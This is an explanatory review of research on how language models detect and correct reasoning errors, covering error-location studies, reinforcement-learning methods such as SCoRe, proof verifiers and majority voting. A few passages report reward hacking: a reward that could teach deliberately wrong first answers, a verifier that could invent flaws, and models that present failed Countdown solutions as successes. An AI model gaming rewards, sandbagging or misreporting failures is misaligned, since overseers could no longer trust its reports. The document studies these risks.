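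The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of each error. The model kept the steps before it, wrote eight new versions of the faulty step at a high temperature, and continued from one that differed from the original. This corrected between 18 and 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected between 5 and 22 percent, so part of the gain came from trying again. The title's phrase "can correct them" overstates the result, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

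Their results also show why initial accuracy matters. On the task of tracking objects, the method corrected 43.9 percent of wrong answers and made 6.7 percent of right answers wrong. At those rates, accuracy would rise from 50 percent to 68.6 percent, but fall from 99 percent to 92.8 percent. The 92.8 percent is probably too low. The 6.7 percent rate comes from only 3 answers out of 45, and the method restarts a right answer only if its reasoning contains a mistake, which is probably rarer in a model that is nearly always right.

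Tyen and colleagues also simulated less reliable hints. For most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the hints were right about 60 to 70 percent of the time. This threshold may explain why GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did worse in Li's experiment when they received their own guesses about the faulty step.

Locating errors has since become much easier for models. On the same five tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found the first wrong step 64 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 62 percent for GPT-4, according to von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

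### The same error in someone else's text

A model may know enough to correct an error and still leave it alone. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's own reply already begins with "The answer is 3." Tsui then let the model continue and measured how often it reached the right answer:

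blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

If a model recovers from 80 percent of errors in the user's text but only 28 percent of errors in its own, its blind spot is 65 percent, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without reasoning training, on errors in problems ranging from trivial sums to competition mathematics. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

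Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 12 percent of cases, and adding "Wait" raised this to 87 percent. With the reasoning mode on, it was right in 84 percent. The models therefore had the necessary knowledge in most of these cases.

It is less clear that they failed because the error was their own. A model has to reply to a user's message that contains an error, but it can stop after an error in its own text. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. "Wait" may work mainly because a model is unlikely to stop right after it, and because such words usually come before a correction in ordinary text.

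The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it measures how often a model corrects a mistake but not how often it abandons a right answer, which can happen after the same word. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that correctly answered 220 to a counting problem. When allowed to reason for longer, it wrote "Wait, I should double-check", decided it had overcounted, and answered 198. Of 80 such changes from right to wrong, 54 involved explicitly reconsidering and abandoning a correct answer.

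The inserted errors also differed from the ones models make on their own. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. In the remaining cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have found the wrong answer convincing regardless of who seemed to have written it.

### Recovering from errors in the middle of a solution

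Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, where they inserted errors near the start of a model's solutions. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The researchers changed the 1.2 in the model's solution to 1.5 and let it continue. Llama 3.3 70B used the wrong rate for one line, then detected the mismatch with the problem and corrected it without being asked.

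| Model | GSM8K, no error inserted | GSM8K, error inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 89% |

These figures fit Tsui's quite well. Models without reasoning training sometimes recovered but usually didn't, while R1 nearly always did. Silver and colleagues differ from Tsui mostly in emphasis, stressing that ordinary models can correct themselves at all.

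Von Recum and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on problems that all of them could already solve. They inserted wrong steps, made-up facts and irrelevant text at several points in the reasoning, and the models nearly always recovered. When they added "Wait" after a wrong step, the share of problems on which a model usually recovered rose by less than 1 percentage point, probably because these models already tend to express doubt at that point.

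At least one of the inserted errors was actually correct, though. In that problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes it 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step gives the new number as 500 plus the original and sets this equal to 12 less than nine times the original. Both are correct, so the model had no error to recover from. If this happened often, the recovery rates for wrong steps are too high.

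A more general problem is that a language model made the changes, and the model under test might never have made them itself. Silver and colleagues accept that this may make recovery artificially easy. For example, the question still gives an overtime rate of 1.2, so an inserted 1.5 is easy to notice.

### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

In the comparison of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat described earlier, Li noticed that the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li's error-depth hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer errors, but more of those errors come from misunderstanding the problem, which makes them harder to correct. Under this hypothesis, weaker models make more calculation errors, which they can fix by rechecking their work.

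After one revision, the difference between DeepSeek and the other two models could easily be due to chance. If DeepSeek's true correction rate were the same as theirs, it would still correct 5 or fewer of its 30 errors about 12 percent of the time. The difference was much larger with up to three rounds of checking and solving again, when GPT-3.5 corrected 68 percent of its errors, Claude 61 percent, and DeepSeek only 20 percent.

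That result is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's errors were harder to correct because the model was stronger. Each model revised only the problems it had got wrong. DeepSeek solved 94 percent of the 500 problems, so the 30 it missed were probably among the hardest, and a few may have had a faulty answer key. GPT-3.5 might have done just as badly on those 30. A fairer test would compare the models on problems that all three had missed.

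The evidence about the type of error is weak too. The models classified their own errors, even though Claude had noticed only 10 percent of its own. According to these labels, 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 37 percent of Claude's and 22 percent of DeepSeek's. If the hypothesis and these labels were right, GPT-3.5 should have corrected clearly more than Claude, but Claude corrected slightly more after one revision.

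All three models are old, and results for newer ones are mixed. In Stav and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate model on BBEH's open-ended questions, yet it corrected only 9 percent of its errors there, while the other four models corrected 14 to 24 percent. But it corrected 25 percent of its errors on the multiple-choice questions, among the highest rates, and every error on SAT. How easily a model can check an answer seems to matter at least as much as how strong the model is.

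### Why attractive mistakes survive a review

Suppose a model has recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away, and the user asks it to check this advice. The model starts from the same question, and the short distance still favours walking. The prompt now also contains the model's own arguments for walking, perhaps that the trip takes a minute and saves fuel. The model can check each argument and find it true. The answer is wrong because it overlooks the need to bring the car, so the model may find no false statement to correct.

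*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "silent divergence" for reasoning that goes wrong without producing a visible error. A model that reconsiders only after a visible error won't correct these cases. Reasoning models sometimes reconsider on suspicion alone, which accounted for 22 to 35 percent of their self-corrections, but this also leads them to question correct reasoning.

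An inserted error is easier to correct because the rest of the text is evidence against it. The text that led to an attractive mistake also supports it during the review. This fits the low correction rates for natural errors in Tsui's study, and the finding that Gemma endorsed its own wrong trivia answers more often than another model's. None of these studies sorted errors by how many people or models share them, so they don't show how much lower f is for attractive mistakes.

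Keeping revision from changing right answers to wrong ones matters most for accurate models. If a model starts at 90 percent accuracy and loses 3 percent of its right answers, revision has to correct more than 27 percent of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. If most of the wrong answers were attractive mistakes and revision corrected only 5 percent of them, accuracy would fall by 2.2 percentage points.

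A review is more likely to find an error if it uses a calculation that the cue doesn't affect. In the bat-and-ball problem, the model can expose its error by adding the two prices and comparing the sum with the stated total, much as on SAT. The car-wash question doesn't state a condition that the model can check its answer against. The model could ask where the car will be when the user arrives, but a general request to check the answer doesn't tell it to do so.

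## Training models to notice and repair mistakes

Writers usually delete their mistakes before anyone reads them, so published text rarely contains a wrong step followed by its correction. A model trained on such text gets little practice at noticing and replacing wrong steps. Developers can provide that practice by changing the training text or by rewarding the model for reaching right answers.

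### Mistakes in the pretraining text

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems, such as finding how many backpacks a school has when that number depends on several others. They kept the arithmetic trivial so that the remaining mistakes would be in logic. The models typically went wrong by starting to calculate a quantity before working out the values it depended on.

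The researchers then put such errors into the training text. Before a correct step, the text sometimes began a wrong one, then broke off with a marker meaning "go back". On problems longer than any in training, accuracy was 78 percent without these false starts. It rose to 88 percent when each step had a 20 percent chance of being preceded by a false start, and to 94 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the models trained on more mistakes were trained on fewer problems.

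The models didn't simply learn to make mistakes, possibly because each wrong step was less common in the training examples than each correct one. Suppose there are two correct next steps and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples start with a wrong one. Each correct step then has a probability of 25 percent and each wrong one about 6 percent, so at a low temperature the model picks a correct step, as in case A of the hundred-writers example. An attractive mistake would be more like case B, because one wrong step would be at least as common as the correct ones. A model trained on such text might often make the mistake and then depend on its ability to go back.

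Noticing errors was easier than repairing them. A model trained only on correct solutions already encoded whether a quantity was ready to calculate. A probe could read this information with 99 percent accuracy, but it recognized only about 60 percent of the model's actual mistakes. Using the probe to send the model back for another random try raised accuracy only from 78 to 80 percent. A perfect detector, with up to ten retries per solution, raised it to 88 percent, still below the best result from training on corrected mistakes.

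Adding the corrections after pretraining was much less effective. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on error-free solutions with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters. Accuracy did not improve significantly. Fine-tuning all the parameters did improve accuracy, but it took so many examples that it resembled further pretraining.

The mistakes were artificial and all of one kind, and each was dropped before any calculation followed from it. The models never had to abandon a wrong idea that had already produced a plausible answer.

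### Why imitating revisions fails

Google DeepMind researchers tried to teach that harder skill in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a new one. Without special training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent.

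The obvious way to train a model to correct its mistakes is to collect successful revisions and have it imitate them. In the table below, f is again the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and b is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Both are calculated from the paper's results. SCoRe is the paper's own method.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | f | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
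| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Imitating the model's successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14% | 2% |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the collected examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training on them changed the model, which then made different ones. The model trained on wrong-and-right pairs became better at correcting the collected mistakes but worse at correcting its own. Second, the models learned to change their answers very little. When the researchers added pairs in which a right solution was followed by another right one, the model trained on pairs scored 55.0 percent on both answers and never changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse.

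Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model trains on its own current mistakes, but it doesn't automatically avoid the second. If training rewards a right second answer, a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. In tests, ordinary reinforcement learning improved both answers without widening the gap between them.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalizes changes to the first:

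stage 1 reward = r₂ − βD

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if wrong, D measures how far the model's first answers have drifted from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Since the first answers can't improve much, the model can increase its reward only by revising them better.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. Apart from a small penalty for drift, the total is

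stage 2 reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

With α = 2, for example, the model receives a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. These rewards could train a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. This did not appear to happen in mathematics, where first answers were equally accurate with and without the bonus.

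In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied all three numbers to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On the second try, it made the calculation easier by replacing the 8 with its remainder, 1. That gave 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

On 500 test problems, a model trained with SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers when revising and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones. Training turned the effect of revision on accuracy from a loss of 11.2 points into a gain of 4.4, and 14.4 of those 15.6 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on single answers alone reached 61.8 percent accuracy on the first try. SCoRe's accuracy after revision was only 2.6 points higher, and it required writing a second solution.

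### Rewarding only the final answer

Most reasoning models learn without being separately asked to revise their answers. A program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. A popular version of this training, called GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem.

An invented example shows how this can teach a model to check its work. A model attempts the bat-and-ball problem 20 times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 5 attempts it happens to check its result by adding the two prices before it answers, and 4 of those attempts are right. Only 3 of the other 15 are right. The average reward is 7/20 = 0.35, so each right attempt is 0.65 above average and each wrong one is 0.35 below. Attempts with the check average 0.8, which is 0.45 above the overall average, and those without it average 0.2, which is 0.15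 below. Training will therefore tend to make the check more common, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

The method doesn't identify which words in a successful attempt caused the success. If the model writes "Wait" in many successful attempts, it becomes more likely to write "Wait", whether or not the word helped.

This training also teaches nothing when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. If the model has a 1 percent chance of avoiding an attractive mistake, the probability that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one right answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the probability falls to 1.6 percent. So this training is slowest to remove the mistakes a model makes most consistently.

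DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known example. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the developers started from a base model and rewarded only the accuracy and format of its answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to reconsider earlier steps. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces a solution in which the model interrupts itself to write "That's an aha moment I can flag here."

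The model's reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers first trained the final model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language.

### How much reflection was there already

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* found that the aha moment, which DeepSeek presented as emerging during training, also occurs in base models from Alibaba's Qwen family, though rarely. These models took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer in fewer than 1 percent of their solutions, or 11 to 44 solutions per model. Four reasoning models did so in 622 to 755 solutions each. Reinforcement learning could therefore have made a rare existing behaviour common.

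The same researchers took failed solutions by two base models, cut them off at various points, and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15 percent of the solutions then reached the right answer. Some would have done so without the phrase, since a fresh continuation from an early point may avoid the error. But the phrase also raised the recovery rate for solutions cut off 90 percent of the way through, which was otherwise almost zero.

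As few as 800 training examples were enough to give a model the habit of expressing doubt, or to remove it. The Qwen models had been pretrained on ordinary text and could already make some corrections, so they may only have needed to learn when to start one. This may be why the result differs from that of Ye and colleagues, who found correction hard to add after pretraining on data that contained no corrections.

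Reasoning models had a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, but their doubts are often misplaced. When the reasoning models questioned a step without having found an error, they were on a wrong path only 24 percent of the time on average.

### Rewarding an honest assessment

Rewarding a model for its final answer can't help with proofs, which often have no final number to compare, and it can also reward faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to both write and judge proofs.

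Mathematicians first scored a collection of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The researchers trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's problems and predicts its score, with the reward

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

The verifier could still earn the full reward on a bad proof by giving it a low score and inventing the problems it listed. So the researchers trained a second model to check whether the listed problems were real. When they added its judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticism, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's proof scores remained equally accurate.

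The model that wrote the proofs had the opposite fault. When it judged its own work in the same reply, it tended to call a proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Its new reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. The self-assessment part depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's and on whether the problems it describes are real. If the model describes the problems accurately, the extreme cases are as follows.

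| Proof | Model's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

Admitting a flaw earns more than hiding it, and repairing it before finishing earns more still.

After this training, the model could improve its proofs by reading its own assessment and trying again. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average score rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts in a row, up to eight. Their own verifier graded this test, so the model may have partly learned to satisfy that verifier. The contest results are better evidence because mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best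 human score was 90.

Those results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues don't report how the model would have done without the reward for self-assessment, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

### Checks after the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "let me double-check", and continue for pages. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests and used another model to find every point where a solution reached a candidate answer. They called each stretch of text between consecutive candidate answers a reflection.

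More than 90 percent of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These percentages slightly understate how useful reflection is. If a model's first answer is right 85 percent of the time, only 15 percent of its solutions need correcting, so a gain of 2 points means that it corrected about one in seven of its wrong answers. A solution can also contain several reflections, only one of which can make the decisive correction. Still, most of the wrong first answers must have gone uncorrected. The models also reflected more on the easier tests than on the harder ones, where there would have been more mistakes to find.

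Training on reflections unexpectedly improved models' first answers much more than their later corrections. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions with many reflections, cut them off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth, and trained two small models on each version. Every version had the same total amount of text, so the one with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the one that stopped at the first answer. It still raised final accuracy by about 4 points more. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer solutions show several routes to the same answer, which would help a model find one at the first attempt.

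Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even fewer useful corrections. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five of its wrong first answers, and all five corrections were to the format. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each solution off after that answer and prompted the model to work out why the attempt had failed, consider what would have happened had it chosen differently, and adjust its strategy. This repaired 43 of the 62 solutions, or 69 percent.

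That is a far higher rate than any ordinary request to revise has achieved on hard problems, but the experiment made the task easier. Every answer was wrong, and asking a model to explain its failure implies that it failed. The researchers didn't try the prompt on right answers, so b is unknown. With an f of 0.69, the prompt would improve a model that starts at 90 percent accuracy only if b stayed below 0.10 × 0.69 / 0.90, or about 8 percent. The researchers also didn't report how many of the 62 the models would have solved by starting again.

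### Checks before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' results apply only to the checks a model makes after it has given an answer. If a model working out a week's milk production writes "times 30, no, a week has 7 days" and then gives the right total, their method would record a right first answer and no correction. Corrections made before the first answer may therefore still account for much of reasoning models' accuracy.

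Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, counted corrections anywhere in a solution. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 solutions by 15 small open models, some trained for long reasoning and some not. Depending on the test, the reasoning models revised an earlier step in 21 to 55 percent of their solutions, compared with 3 to 15 percent for the others. To find out whether this predicts success, the researchers calculated

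lift = P(right | behaviour present) − P(right | behaviour absent)

Self-correction had a lift of 12 points in language models and 20 points in models that also process images, while expressions of uncertainty had a negative lift. These results don't establish cause and effect, because models have more to correct and more reason for doubt on hard problems.

A better comparison used eight solutions to each of 250 mathematics problems by the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B. On the same problem, the reasoning version was right 27 percentage points more often when it corrected itself than when it didn't. The difference for the ordinary version was 8 points. Across all solutions, self-correction was linked much more strongly with success when the solution contained at least one identified fault, with a difference of 39 points.

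This fits the idea that corrections along the way are useful, but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled the solutions. It may have been more likely to call a change a correction if the solution ended up right. The same problem affects the study's most striking result. Language models whose confidence GPT-4o judged appropriate were right 99.6 percent of the time, and the others 20 percent, but GPT-4o would naturally judge confidence misplaced after seeing that the answer was wrong.

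The benefit may also shrink as models improve. In a family of Qwen models that process images, the gain from self-correction fell from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 6 points at 32 billion. Models can also learn to correct themselves without reinforcement learning. One version of the open model OLMo 3, trained only to imitate long reasoning, corrected itself in 34.5 percent of its solutions, while a version trained to imitate ordinary answers did so in 1 percent.

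### When going back saves work

In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) worked out mathematically how much a model can gain by going back within a chain of thought. The gain depends on whether the model can find its earliest mistake.

In a problem with 20 steps and two equally tempting options at each step, where only one path leads to the solution, a random attempt succeeds about once in a million (2²⁰) tries. If the model identifies the first wrong step after each failure and never repeats it, each failure settles at least one more step, so the model needs at most 21 attempts. This saves attempts because rejecting an early step also rules out every path that continues from it.

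If the model finds errors only in the second half of its solutions, it must try every way of continuing from a bad start before it revises the start. Wolf and colleagues prove that in this case, its chance of taking the right first step stays the same throughout the first 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) failed attempts.

Real models can't identify errors with certainty, so the theory lets each criticism make a step less likely without excluding it:

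new score = old score − η × (number of times the model has rejected the step)

The scores are logits, so each rejection divides the step's odds by e^η. If the model identifies the first wrong step with probability p and otherwise rejects the last correct one, the best value of η is log(p/(1 − p)). A model that is right 80 percent of the time should therefore divide the odds by 4. The researchers show that this rule is optimal in a simplified version of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to add one attempt after another.

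The theory assumes that the model gives every correct step some probability and doesn't return to a path it has rejected. Real models often break the second assumption. Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models can loop, which accounts for many of the models' failures. They did find that a small Qwen model could often identify the first wrong step in arithmetic and equations, but the researchers had inserted those errors themselves.

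Tempting mistakes often come early in the reasoning. In the bat-and-ball problem, the error comes before any arithmetic, so a model that rechecks only its subtraction is in the second situation, where more attempts hardly help. This may partly explain why double-checking after an answer achieves so little, although the theory doesn't deal with such checks separately.

### Whether the model admits a failure

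A model that can't repair an error can still tell the user about it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects such admissions. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first trained a small Qwen model on examples that included admissions of failure and then rewarded it only for solving puzzles.

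Twenty runs of the second stage, differing only in random seed, produced models that solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles and admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68 percent before the training to 63 percent after it, with ten models above the starting level and ten below. So reinforcement learning didn't consistently teach the models to hide their failures. Because the reward didn't depend on whether a model admitted failure, the admission rate was left to chance.

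Some models also presented wrong solutions as successes in 9 to 28 percent of their failures. The solve rate alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one of these models to another.

The researchers tested this explanation with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90 percent. When the model had learned to use the phrase only after a certain marker, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed puzzles also made admissions more consistent, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

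Countdown is a narrow task, and most of these models had only 1.5 billion parameters. Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters also varied widely in how often they admitted failure, but their ability to solve the puzzles varied more than that of the smaller models. Even so, the result supports DeepSeekMath-V2's approach of giving honest assessment its own reward.

### Everyday questions without an answer key

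Training on mathematics and code works because a program can check the answers. Most everyday questions have no answer key, so any improvement on them has to carry over from other subjects or come from a different kind of reward.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, describes one stage of R1's training that used only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks and a later stage that added rewards from models trained to predict what people prefer. Preference rewards can teach a model to be helpful, but they can also reinforce mistakes that appeal to raters. If the people or models rating the answers think walking 50 metres to a car wash is good advice, training will reward it.

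R1 was about as selective as people on Li and colleagues' paired everyday questions, although it still missed 15 percent of the cases in which an object had to be present. Habits from mathematics may have carried over, but R1's training also included ordinary questions and preference rewards, so we can't tell from its score which part of the training helped.

Other evidence suggests that the carry-over is uneven. Nyandwi and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions about short texts, getting 54 percent right compared with 58 percent. The ordinary models took more shortcuts on these questions, and the shortcuts often worked.

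The training may also be less effective in some languages. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to three models and tested them on mathematics in Korean, in which they reasoned less well than in English. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 3.4 points. The trained models showed real self-correction in only 2 to 29 percent of cases when given wrong solutions to correct. Reinforcement learning worked better after further training had connected the models' Korean to their existing reasoning ability in English. If a change of language can keep a model from using a skill it has, a change from mathematics to everyday tasks might too, though none of these studies tested that.

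The checks a model learns may also be too specific. Training on mathematics rewards a model for substituting a result into an equation or repeating a calculation by another method. Neither check would reveal that the car is still at home, and training on equations does little to teach a model one that would.

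## Sampling many answers and taking the most common

A developer can have a model answer the same question many times and return the answer that comes up most often. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The model writes a separate chain of thought each time, at a temperature high enough for the chains to differ, and the vote counts only the final answers. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, write the winner of a vote among m samples as

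â = arg max_a Σ 1[a_i = a]

The term in the sum is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a.

A vote counts the answers from many chains, while a single run at a low temperature follows one chain by picking the most probable token at each step. For the question about Mia's pens, one chain might multiply 4 by 3 and another might subtract 3 dollars four times. Both end in 8, so both count toward that answer. The method depends on wrong chains splitting their votes, which they usually do because mistakes in different places tend to produce different numbers.

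### How the right answer wins or loses

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30 percent of its samples. In the first case, the wrong samples are split evenly among 14 answers, each with 5 percent of the total. In the second, half of all samples give the same tempting wrong answer, and the remaining 20 percent are scattered among other wrong answers. The table shows roughly how often a vote would return the right answer in each case.

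| Samples | Wrong answers scattered | One attractive mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 90% | 15% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1% |

As with the hundred writers, the right answer only needs more votes than any other. But when a wrong answer is more common, each extra sample makes the vote more likely to choose it, as in Condorcet's theorem. In Wunderlich's car-wash test, a vote would remove the occasional error of a model that usually chose driving, but it would not help the 33 models that never did.

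Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a vote among m samples fails to return the more probable answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is then

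U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If each of m samples is right with probability ρ, V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). With 100 samples, this bound is about 14 percent for both ρ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4. The vote is therefore right at least 86 percent of the time when ρ = 0.6, but wrong at least 86 percent of the time when ρ = 0.4. Taking more samples reduces V but does not change B.

### How often wrong answers coincide

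Whether wrong answers scatter is something researchers can measure. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses the collision index, which is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random from the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With four wrong samples, C = (4 × 3)/(4 × 3) = 1 if all four agree. If two agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, C = (2 × 1)/(4 × 3) = 1/6. If all four differ, C = 0.

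Althoubi studied whether reasoning makes errors coincide more often. Alibaba's Qwen3 models suit this question because the same network can answer with or without a long chain of thought, whereas a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually also differ in training and size. Althoubi took eight samples per problem on five tests, for a total of 74,944. Half came from two Qwen3 models in both modes, and the rest from four other models. The tests included AMC, a school mathematics competition like AIME; MATH-500, a set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

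| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand (½¹⁰). The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two networks. Four of the ten differences are also too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

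Selection could also bias the comparison, because the index requires at least two wrong samples per problem, and fewer problems meet that requirement when a model reasons. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had 25 such problems with reasoning and 117 without, and the 25 were probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only problems where both modes had made at least two errors. The index was higher with reasoning in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few problems left.

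Faulty answer keys could still explain part of the increase. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a more accurate model will more often agree on the right one, and the index will count this as a shared mistake. I doubt this explains most of the effect, since that would take many faulty keys.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more as reasoning gets longer. Althoubi's results don't contradict this, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, rather than longer reasoning with shorter.

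### Why the net cost was small

If reasoning makes errors coincide, voting should help reasoning models less. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others, counting each Qwen3 mode as a model. But the reasoning models had fewer errors left to fix. Althoubi divided each gain by the share of problems the model had still been getting wrong:

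(accuracy with 8 samples − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1)

This came to 25 percent for both groups.

Reasoning also has an offsetting effect, because it reduces the number of problems where fewer than half the samples are right, and those are the main ones where a vote can go wrong. For the two Qwen3 networks, they made up an average of 13.6 percent of problems with reasoning on and 36.9 percent with it off. When only a minority of samples were right, the right answer still won the vote 9.8 percent of the time in reasoning models and 14.4 percent in the others. We would expect a lower rate in reasoning models if their errors coincide more, but the difference could be due to chance.

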